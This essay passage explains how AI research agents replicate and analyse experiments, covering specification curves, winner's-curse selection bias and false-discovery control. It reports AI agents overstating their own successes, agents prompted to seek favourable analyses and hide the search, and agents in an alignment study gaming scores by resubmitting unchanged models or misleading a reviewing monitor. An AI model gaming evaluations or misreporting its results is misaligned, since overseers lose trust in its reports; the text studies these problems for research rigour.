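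PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, grades the code without running it or checking the results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, 2025). A good score means that the code appears to match the method in the paper. Checking a finding also requires running the code and examining the results.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested newer agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one result, a tolerance, and a limit on computing time. They then sorted the papers by what the authors had released.

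| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code; public data | 33 | 15% |

All four agents did worst when they had to write the method themselves. Together they succeeded in only 13 of 132 such attempts. In 38 of the 132, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, it ran the wrong experiment. The agents rarely ran out of resources, and failed attempts across the whole benchmark used 29% of their computing budget on average. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually tested the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before starting the compute-heavy run.

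These figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do. Because of cost, Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and they gave each agent one attempt per paper. The best of their four agents was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. Claude and other leading models already rerun published code almost perfectly on CORE-Bench, though implementing a method from its description is harder.

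Missing code may also explain less of the decline than the table suggests. Authors decide whether to release code, and those who don't may write vaguer papers or use more complicated methods. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same papers with and without the code.

Failed attempts are a bigger worry than the low success rate for anyone who wants to use agents to replicate experiments. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Because no human repeated the same experiments on the same machines, Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell how many of these failures came from the agent, from chance or hardware, or from an error in the paper. In seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the text, so an agent could follow the text and still fail to match the reported result.

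The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They reported 128 successes, while a separate auditing model confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, of which the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported too few, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from the conference ICML, in which the organizers sensibly checked every claimed falsification themselves.

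### When the replicator fills the gap in the same way

A replicator that thinks too much like the original researcher can cause false agreement. This is harder to catch than the false alarms an incompetent replicator causes, because people investigate a result that differs from the original but not one that matches.

The cancer biologists often had to guess at missing details. When one paper left out how to grow prostate tumours in mice, the team used the replicating laboratory's usual method. Laboratories work differently, so an omission that matters has some chance of producing a different result. That chance is smaller when the original agent and the replicating agent are copies of the same language model, because they tend to fill gaps in the same way. If the model tends to write scripts that cut replies off at 60 tokens, both agents may do it. The replication would then also give 25%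 because of the truncation, even if all its code was new.

Suppose an effect appears only under one value of an unstated setting, and each replicator independently has a 30% chance of choosing that value. With three replicators, the chance that at least one chooses differently and exposes the problem is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If each has a 90% chance of choosing that value, the chance of exposing the problem falls to 27%. If all three run on one model that always chooses that value by default, they never expose it. These percentages are invented, but measurements of how often different models make the same errors suggest that switching to another developer's model only partly solves the problem of replicators making the same choices.

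A more complete description would make an experiment easier to repeat. In the study of ten alignment failures by Chen and colleagues, the agents' method write-ups were frozen before the results came in, so the agents couldn't adjust them to suit the outcome. But a write-up from that stage can still miss choices that the agent makes later, while coding. The agent may also not notice that it has made a choice if the setting seems too ordinary to mention.

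The Brazilian protocols suggest a better procedure for AI replicators. Before writing any code, the replicating agent would list everything the description leaves open, such as the length of replies, the system prompt, the number of passes through the training data and how garbled answers are handled. It would then run the experiment with several values for each, including some it would not normally choose. This exposes the cut-off even if every available agent prefers 60 tokens. Another agent or a person could then compare the list with the original code and look for settings that both agents had overlooked.

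The replicating agent should also work without knowing the reported result, as the Brazilian laboratories did. An agent that knows the reported result is 25% may treat its own first result of 40% as a bug and change its settings until the number falls.

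## Choices in the analysis that can change the conclusion

The agent that ran the original study can also adjust settings until a result looks right, even after the experiment is over. In the deception example, the lie rate fell from 42% to 25% of all test items. If the agent leaves out evasive and unclear replies, on the grounds that a model that takes no position hasn't lied, the rate falls from 55% to 41%. If it counts honest answers instead, their share of all items rises from 35% to 36%.

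A competent researcher could defend any of these rules. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". These choices include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and how to combine measures.

### Four ordinary choices

Simmons and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much these choices can raise the rate of false positives. They drew random numbers for groups of 20 imaginary participants, all from the same distribution, so there was no real effect. A single test at the usual 5% threshold should give a false positive 5% of the time. They simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often a researcher who was free to make some of these choices could find at least one significant result.

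| Freedom | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The false-positive rate climbs so steeply because the four choices can be combined, which allows roughly 70 different analyses of one study. If those analyses were independent, at least one would give a false positive more than 95% of the time. They overlap heavily, so the rate is 61%. With a stricter significance threshold of 1%, the four choices still gave false positives 21.5% of the time.

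The same team then ran a real experiment to produce evidence for an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Their first write-up reports that 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, judging by their birth dates. The difference was statistically significant, and every statement in the write-up was true. The full version adds that there were 34 students and a third song, that the team asked the students roughly a dozen questions, and that it checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The difference was significant only after controlling for the age of each student's father.

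The 61% figure is the error rate for someone who uses all four freedoms when no effect exists. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers do this and how often they study real effects. The two are easy to confuse. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a post on the Replication Index blog, recalls that the simulation shook psychology by suggesting that most published results could be false.

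### Forking paths without a search

Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that choices in the analysis can undermine a significance test even when researchers run only one analysis. A significance test assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led to a different test, there were several ways to reach a significant result.

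One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study reporting that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers combined the two colours, but a difference in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another study, published in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Gelman and Loken accept that neither team tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. Each choice may have seemed the only sensible one to a team looking at its own data.

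An agent can do the same thing in good faith. Suppose it reads the fine-tuned model's replies, notices many evasions, and decides to leave them out because evading is not lying. If evasions had become rarer, it might have counted them as dishonesty. The method would look good either way, even though the agent would have run only one analysis.

Gelman and Loken add that these choices matter much less when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are accurate. A method that cut lying from 42% to 2% would probably look effective under almost any scoring rule.

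### One path in the code, many in the data

Rerunning the experiment cannot reveal any of this, because it only repeats the analysis the agent chose. The final script usually omits analyses that the agent did not run, or ran and discarded.

Publishing the data helps in principle, because readers can then try other analyses. Simmons and colleagues supported this but doubted it would solve the problem. Few readers have time to reanalyse a paper, and a researcher who leaves a condition out of the report can leave it out of the data too.

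The best evidence on how much choices in the analysis matter comes from studies that give many teams the same data. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. Nate Breznau and colleagues later asked 73 teams one question about immigration and support for the welfare state, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors identified in that study explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and that 95.2% remained unexplained.

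Having many teams analyze the same data takes a lot of human labor. One such project in finance, with 164 teams, took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. AI agents greatly reduce that labor. They also let researchers change an analyst's beliefs or goals while keeping everything else the same, which is difficult with people.

### What happens when the analyst wants a result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran this experiment 4,946 times. They used three datasets: the soccer data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own variables, exclusions and statistical model. Each ran on one of four language models and had one of five personas. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected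 it to be true. The other two were told to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these was also told not to disclose this search in the report.

Another AI model audited each run, with access to the full transcript, and passed 67%. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one, depending on the dataset. The audit caught some of the manipulation, rejecting 57% of the runs by the most extreme persona compared with 23% of the neutral ones. This narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

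Expecting a result made little difference in this study. Personas that believed the hypothesis and personas that doubted it reached fairly similar conclusions, and most of the shift came from the explicit instruction to search.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief stated in an agent's instructions could be enough to change its conclusion. They gave agents four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare and whether coffee is good for health. Each agent's instructions contained a short paragraph of opinion, then a request to analyse the data rigorously, but didn't tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 specifications (complete sets of analytic choices) in ten rounds of ten, then picked one to report.

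Agents with opposite beliefs reported different and often opposite conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The team then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes. About 40% of the gap remained, so the agents' choices could create disagreement even when the data contained no real link.

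The difference between the two studies may come from their designs. Miao and colleagues' agents had 100 results to choose from, received a reminder of their perspective before every round, and were told to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. These conditions probably gave an agent's belief more chances to influence its work. They are also fairly close to how a research agent works when it has a favourite hypothesis and a large budget.

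Reviewers did not stop the biased reports. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and the gaps above come only from reports that passed. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 78% of them. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis was good. But they saw about as much detail as a typical publication gives, which did not include the other analyses the agent had tried. Each agent had to save a clean script that reproduced its final result and contained none of its other analyses. Two agents could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and rerunning their scripts could reproduce both results.

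### Bias in exploring and bias in selecting

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could see where the bias entered. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results, but the gap grew from round to round as they decided what to try next (bias in exploration). At the end, each side tended to report a result that suited its belief better than the average of its last round (bias in selection). Both biases contributed substantially on all four questions.

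Exploration can go wrong even when every step is honest. In the logs, two agents on opposite sides of the immigration question found much the same small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent added controls in case differences between countries were distorting it. The controls were reasonable, but only the agent whose position the result went against added them. Human researchers do something similar when they look for bugs only after a disappointing experiment.

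Publishing all 100 specifications would expose biased selection, because readers could compare the reported result with the other 99. To detect biased exploration, someone has to explore the same data from a different starting point, since the 100 specifications would already lean towards the agent's belief.

### Agreement after review

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether agents would settle on the best analysis if they could criticize each other's work. They used 150 agents and ten years of trading data for one large stock-market fund. The agents disagreed at first, mostly because they made a few identifiable choices differently. For example, agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

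Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed the spread of results, even though 42% of the agents switched to a different measure. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but largely through imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If agents have read each other's reports, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is right.

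Gao and Xiao next examined ten published papers from a leading management journal. Their system first reproduced the main estimates of all ten. One agent then listed the alternative choices in each analysis, a second decided which were valid before seeing any results, and a third ran the 1,755 valid combinations, or specifications. A conclusion "survived" a specification if the effect was statistically significant and in the published direction.

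The main result held in more than half of the specifications for only two of the ten papers, and in none for two others. The direction of the effect held much more often than its significance. In one paper, 95% of specifications gave an effect in the published direction but only 3% gave one that was also significant, mainly because the authors had treated observations from the same region as more independent than they were. Five papers made a specific robustness claim that their own data did not support.

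These figures are weak evidence about published research in general, because there were only ten papers and Gao and Xiao picked half of them deliberately. A low survival rate can also mean that the study was too small to produce significant results reliably. Sometimes the exercise supported the published conclusion. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect in the published direction, although the effect was probably about half the published size. A high survival rate can also mislead. Another conclusion survived in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed the effect before the treatment took place.

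### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the analysis plan before anyone has seen the data. It prevents the data from influencing the choice of test, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe. It works only if the plan is detailed. When Miao and colleagues specified in advance which measures of immigration and welfare support their agents should use, agents with opposite beliefs still reached different results through their remaining choices.

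A complete plan still commits the study to a single analysis, and that analysis may be unusual. Two agents could preregister different scoring rules for the deception experiment, and one could honestly report a 17-point improvement while the other honestly reports one point. Preregistration also needs some control over access to the data, because an agent could otherwise run a half-hour experiment, choose the best analysis and then register it as a plan. A timestamp is more convincing when the agent could not have had the data, for instance because the plan predates the release of the model being tested.

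Strict plans can also get in the way when something unexpected happens, such as a fine-tuned model producing garbled text. Simmons and colleagues allowed exploration, but suggested that researchers either label it as such or follow it with an exact repeat of the design and analysis that worked. The repeat is a burden for a psychologist who has to recruit more students, but an agent can often generate 400 new test items in an afternoon.

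### Showing the alternatives

A researcher can run all the defensible analyses, rather than just one, and show the results in order of size in what is called a specification curve. Miao and colleagues built one for the immigration question from 4,392 specifications that had passed review, and the estimated effect was negative in 71% of them. The curve also shows which choices affect the estimate. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

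Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the valid specifications. For a reported result t, it is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t).

Suppose reviewers accept 200 specifications for the deception experiment, and the agent reports a drop in lying of 17 percentage points. If 4 of the 200 give a drop of at least 17 points, the smaller share is 4/200, or 2%, and m is 0.04, so the agent has reported one of the most extreme results available. If 60 of the 200 do, m is 0.6 and the result is unremarkable. If the 200 specifications are independent, the estimate of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is only a rough guide.

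If analysts reported typical specifications, about 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05. The figure was 13.5% among 897 specifications from 42 human teams that had studied the immigration question. It rose to 40% among the teams' statistically significant specifications, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting, but it could also partly reflect sound methods that people use and agents rarely use.

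A small m-value does not show that a claim is false. In the deception example, all 200 specifications might show a drop of at least 10 points, in which case the method works and the agent has only exaggerated its effect. A large m-value does not show that a claim is true either, because every specification might rely on the same faulty judge.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Generating the specifications for the immigration question cost about $100, and Gao and Xiao's assessments cost a median of $56 per paper.

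### Who decides which analyses are valid

All these methods need a list of valid specifications, and the answer can depend heavily on who writes it. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat their assessment of the ten papers. The two models agreed on the validity of 66% of the options that both had listed, and on the overall verdict for six papers. For one paper, the models chose different significance tests, and the conclusion survived in none of the first model's specifications but 38% of the second's. For another, the survival rate was 10% or 46% depending on the model, because only the first model included an adjustment for an existing trend.

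A list of analysis choices that is too short hides uncertainty. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic method, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Balaji and colleagues built their list from the code of 223 analyses of the soccer data, 204 by agents and 19 by people. They found 317 separate decisions, of which 17 were both common and contested. An earlier fixed list of categories had missed a third of the agents' recorded choices. The written reports left out 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code.

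Including too many analyses is also a problem, because poor ones can make a sound result look fragile. Anyone who wants to discredit a finding can keep adding bad specifications until it does. Having the validity of each analysis judged before any results exist, as Gao and Xiao did, removes the temptation to judge it by its result. Publishing the reasons for each judgment lets other researchers dispute them. Someone who understands the subject still has to settle real disagreements about method.

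### The same choices in an alignment experiment

The studies of AI analysts used mostly social, economic and biomedical data. Miao and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to evaluations of AI models, but they did not test this. Alignment experiments involve enough choices in the analysis that the conclusion could depend on them. Suppose an agent extends the deception study with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect when the model is lying.

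| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Layer (which stage of the model's processing the probe reads) | The middle layer; the layer that works best on the training data; several layers combined |
| Checkpoint (which saved copy of the model to test) | The last copy; the copy with the lowest error on validation data |
| Threshold (the probe score that counts as a lie) | 0.5; the score that gives 1% false alarms on honest answers |
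| Exclusions | None; garbled replies; items where the model's beliefs are inconsistent |
| Aggregation | Average or highest score within a reply; average over all items or over categories of item |

Whether the analysis weights every test item equally or every category equally can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 350 of the 400 test items concern business and 50 concern medicine. Fine-tuning reduces the number of lies on the business items from 154 to 70, but raises it on the medical items from 14 to 30. If every item counts equally, the lie rate falls from 42% to 25%. If the two categories count equally, it rises from 36% to 40%.

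With only four options for each of the five choices, there are 1,024 specifications, most of which need no new experiment. If the agent has saved the model's replies and internal activity for each checkpoint, it can compute the whole specification curve from those files and publish it with the headline number.

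## Reporting the best of many runs

The 1,024 specifications in the probe example are all ways of analysing a single experiment. A research agent can also run 150 different experiments and report the one that scored highest. Every score includes some luck, and the highest of 150 probably includes a lot of it.

### How much the best score exaggerates

Suppose the agent tries 150 equally good training methods. Each produces a model that would answer 50% of all possible test questions correctly, and the agent scores each model on 200 questions. The standard error of a score, which is roughly how far it tends to land from the true value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent scores is on average about 2.65 standard errors, or 9 points, above the true value. The agent will therefore typically report a method that scores about 59% but is no better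 than the other 149.

| Equally good methods tried | Excess in the best score, 200 questions | Excess in the best score, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 4 | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 16 | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

The excess grows slowly after the first few attempts, and using ten times as many questions cuts it by about two thirds. It is also smaller when the methods' scores rise and fall together, as they tend to do on a shared set of questions. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from 9.4 points to about 6.6. Real methods also differ in quality, so a winner is usually better than average as well as lucky.

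Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated the scores of language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. They also scored the instructions on 600 separate items. When the program selected on 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, so the program often chose among changes that did harm.

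### Why a rerun returns the inflated score

Suppose the winning model always gives the same answer to the same question. It answers half of all possible questions correctly, but the 200 in the test happened to include 118 that it gets right. Anyone who scores it again on those 200 questions will get 59%. On 200 new questions from the same source, the expected score is 50%.

Sampling new answers or retraining with a new seed removes the luck that came from those steps, but not the advantage of a favourable set of test questions. That advantage can grow if the agent uses each score to decide what to try next, a practice called adaptive reuse of the test set.

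A small fresh sample is often enough to remove the bias in a reported gain. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items did this, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, note that a reader may also want to know how well the whole search would do if someone reran it and used its winner on new data. Their protocol, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates when the search ends and sets aside a separate pool of test items. It splits the pool many times, uses one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other part to score them, and averages the results. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, using SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one.

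### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues shows how much selection matters in alignment research, because its agents tried about 150 or more methods for nearly every problem. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, one at a time, by training small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the team chose a model with plenty of room to improve.

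Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, with about 200 test items per benchmark on average. The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap (0.45/0.60). The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

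One monitor checked that each method's code used no benchmark data and no answers from a stronger model, and another compared the code with the agent's write-up. The system froze each write-up before the results came in, but this doesn't correct for selecting the highest score, which is partly due to luck even if all 150 write-ups are honest.

| Failure | Methods in the search | Gap closed by the winner |
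|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's beliefs) | 221 | 26% |

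Chen and colleagues say that the winning score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. The bias is probably small compared with the largest gains. For a model that starts at 50%, nine points of accuracy is 18% of the gap to 100%, and averaging over several benchmarks shrinks that further, so luck cannot account for a gain of 82%. The bias could matter more for sycophancy, where the gain is only 26%, and for the ranking of methods near the top of a leaderboard.

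### What the generalization tests establish

For each failure, the team held out one benchmark that the agents never saw, which had to involve the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. For two failures, power seeking and privacy violation, the held-out benchmark was an unseen part of one the agents were already optimizing, which makes the test easier. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no general effect and each comparison were a coin toss, ten wins out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand.

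The team also used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test to try to provoke the misbehaviour. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. For this test, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. Choosing this way biases the chosen method's held-out score upward, but the team made no further selection using Petri results. Models trained with the chosen methods were safer than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also kept their gains on the held-out benchmarks when the team applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

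This is good evidence that the methods reduce the targeted behaviours, and that the improvement isn't limited to one set of questions or one small model. Both the test items and the models were new, so this tested much more than a rerun would have.

There is much less evidence that the winner is better than other decent methods. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, with overlapping margins of error. On prompt injection, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the similar scores, including a limit to how much safe behaviour such small models can learn. Selection would also contribute, because part of the winner's leaderboard lead is luck and would not carry over to Petri.

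A method can also pass one held-out benchmark without generalizing to others. In a separate experiment, a team of agents optimized for only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark from the main study. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

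### Hidden costs, lucky scores and the human comparison

The study tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. But a method failed only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 items per test, a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points would pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely by chance as ten wins out of ten, so the methods probably do weaken instruction-following.

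After the runs, a monitor checked 1,601 transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. The team excluded all 39 runs, only one of which had reached the top three on its leaderboard. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. But an agent could get almost the same chance of a lucky score without breaking any rule by changing the learning rate slightly and submitting again.

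Selection also affects the comparison with people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea but could not test or revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the humans closed 20%. But the agents' average is taken over the winners of long searches, while the humans' is taken over six untested proposals. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the agents' method does 20% better. Chen and colleagues also do not consider the comparison with people a direct one, and conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

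In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Here the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the 65% is biased upward, like any other score chosen as the best of many.

### False discoveries among many hypotheses

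An agent that reports every hypothesis that passes a test, rather than only the best one, can also report many false findings. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Its experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power), and 5% of false hypotheses pass by chance. On average, it will report 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones (5% of 900), so 36% of its findings will be false even though each test has only a 5% false positive rate. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

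One independent replication of the 125 findings, with the same power and threshold, leaves 64 true findings and about 2 false ones. The false share drops from 36% to 3%, but 16 true findings also fail to replicate.

Now suppose 20 of the 900 false hypotheses involve a confound. For example, a training method might make replies longer, and the judge might rate longer replies as more honest. The experiment then detects a difference as reliably as it would detect a real effect, and so does every replication that uses the same judge.

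| Positive results required | True findings | False findings without confounds | False findings with 20 confounded hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 (36% of findings) | 60 (43%) |
| 2 | 64 | 2 (3%) | 15 (19%) |
| 3 | 51 | 0.1 (0.2%) | 10 (17%) |

More replications won't bring the last column below 17%, because a result caused by a shared flaw replicates as often as a true effect does. Comparing replies of equal length would distinguish the two.

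### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way to control the false discovery rate, which works on p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect.

If someone runs m tests and accepts every p-value up to a cut-off t, chance should produce at most about m × t false findings. If k results pass, the false share is at most about m × t / k. To keep this share at or below a target q, the cut-off must be no higher than k × q / m. The procedure therefore sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no higher than k × q / m, where k is its position in the list, and accepts it and every p-value before it.

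Here is an example with ten tests and a target of 5%:

| Rank k | p-value | k × 0.05 / 10 | Below its limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 to 10 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.74 | 0.040 to 0.050 | No | No |

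Seven results would pass the usual 5% threshold, but only four pass under this procedure. The third result misses its own limit but still passes because the fourth meets its limit.

The procedure would keep about 39 true findings and 2 false ones from the 1,000 hypotheses, assuming no confounds and normally distributed test results. The replication also left about 2 false findings but kept 64 true ones. Replication does better because it collects new data on the 125 promising hypotheses, while the correction can only apply a stricter test to the existing data.

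### When the number of tests is not fixed

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure requires all the p-values before any result can be declared significant. A research agent produces p-values one at a time, and often chooses its next hypothesis after seeing the last result. Online methods test each result for significance as it arrives.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) presents a system for AI scientists built around an online method called LORD. Each test uses up some of the permitted error and each discovery restores some, so the threshold is strict during a run without discoveries and loosens after a success. In an illustrative run with five tests and a 5% target, the first threshold is 0.00027. A p-value of 0.00009 passes, which raises the next threshold to 0.00247. The second p-value, 0.048, fails, though it would count as significant on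 its own. The third, 0.00001, passes, and the last two fail. Testing everything at 5% would have given three discoveries instead of two.

In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false without control and about 1% with LORD. The target was 5%, so the method was stricter than needed and probably missed some real effects. Sargsyan's software prevents anyone from running a test without counting it against the budget. It also gives each hypothesis its own portion of the validation data, because earlier results could otherwise influence later tests on the same data. The drawback is that with 100 hypotheses, each test has only a hundredth of the data.

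E-values are another way to handle a stream of tests. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It works like the money held by someone who starts with $1 and bets, test after test, that an effect exists. If there is none, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore significant at the 5% level, whenever the betting stops. By contrast, a researcher who keeps checking an ordinary p-value and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will get a false positive much more than 5% of the time.

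One formula for turning a p-value into an e-value is e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50, and a p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5.

### Agents that use these controls

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test hypotheses stated in ordinary language. One agent derives a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test for it without seeing the data. Another model checks that the test is relevant. A second agent runs the test and returns a p-value, which the system converts to an e-value and multiplies into a running product. For a 10% error rate, POPPER accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 10.

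In one example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third attempt produced no p-value. The fourth gave 0.00047 and raised the total to 30.78, enough to accept the hypothesis. The total comes to 30.78 only if the third attempt, though abandoned, also halved it.

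Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between them. POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of these false hypotheses, close to its target, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, it accepted up to 34% of the false ones. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well as POPPER on one set of hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. Results also depended on the quality of the model, and with Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model of the time, the false-positive rate on that set was 78%.

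Shuffling removes confounds along with real effects, so these error rates include only errors caused by chance or bad tests. POPPER also limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately, and Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work. With a 10% error rate and 60% power, the 1,000 hypotheses would yield 60 true findings and 90 false ones.

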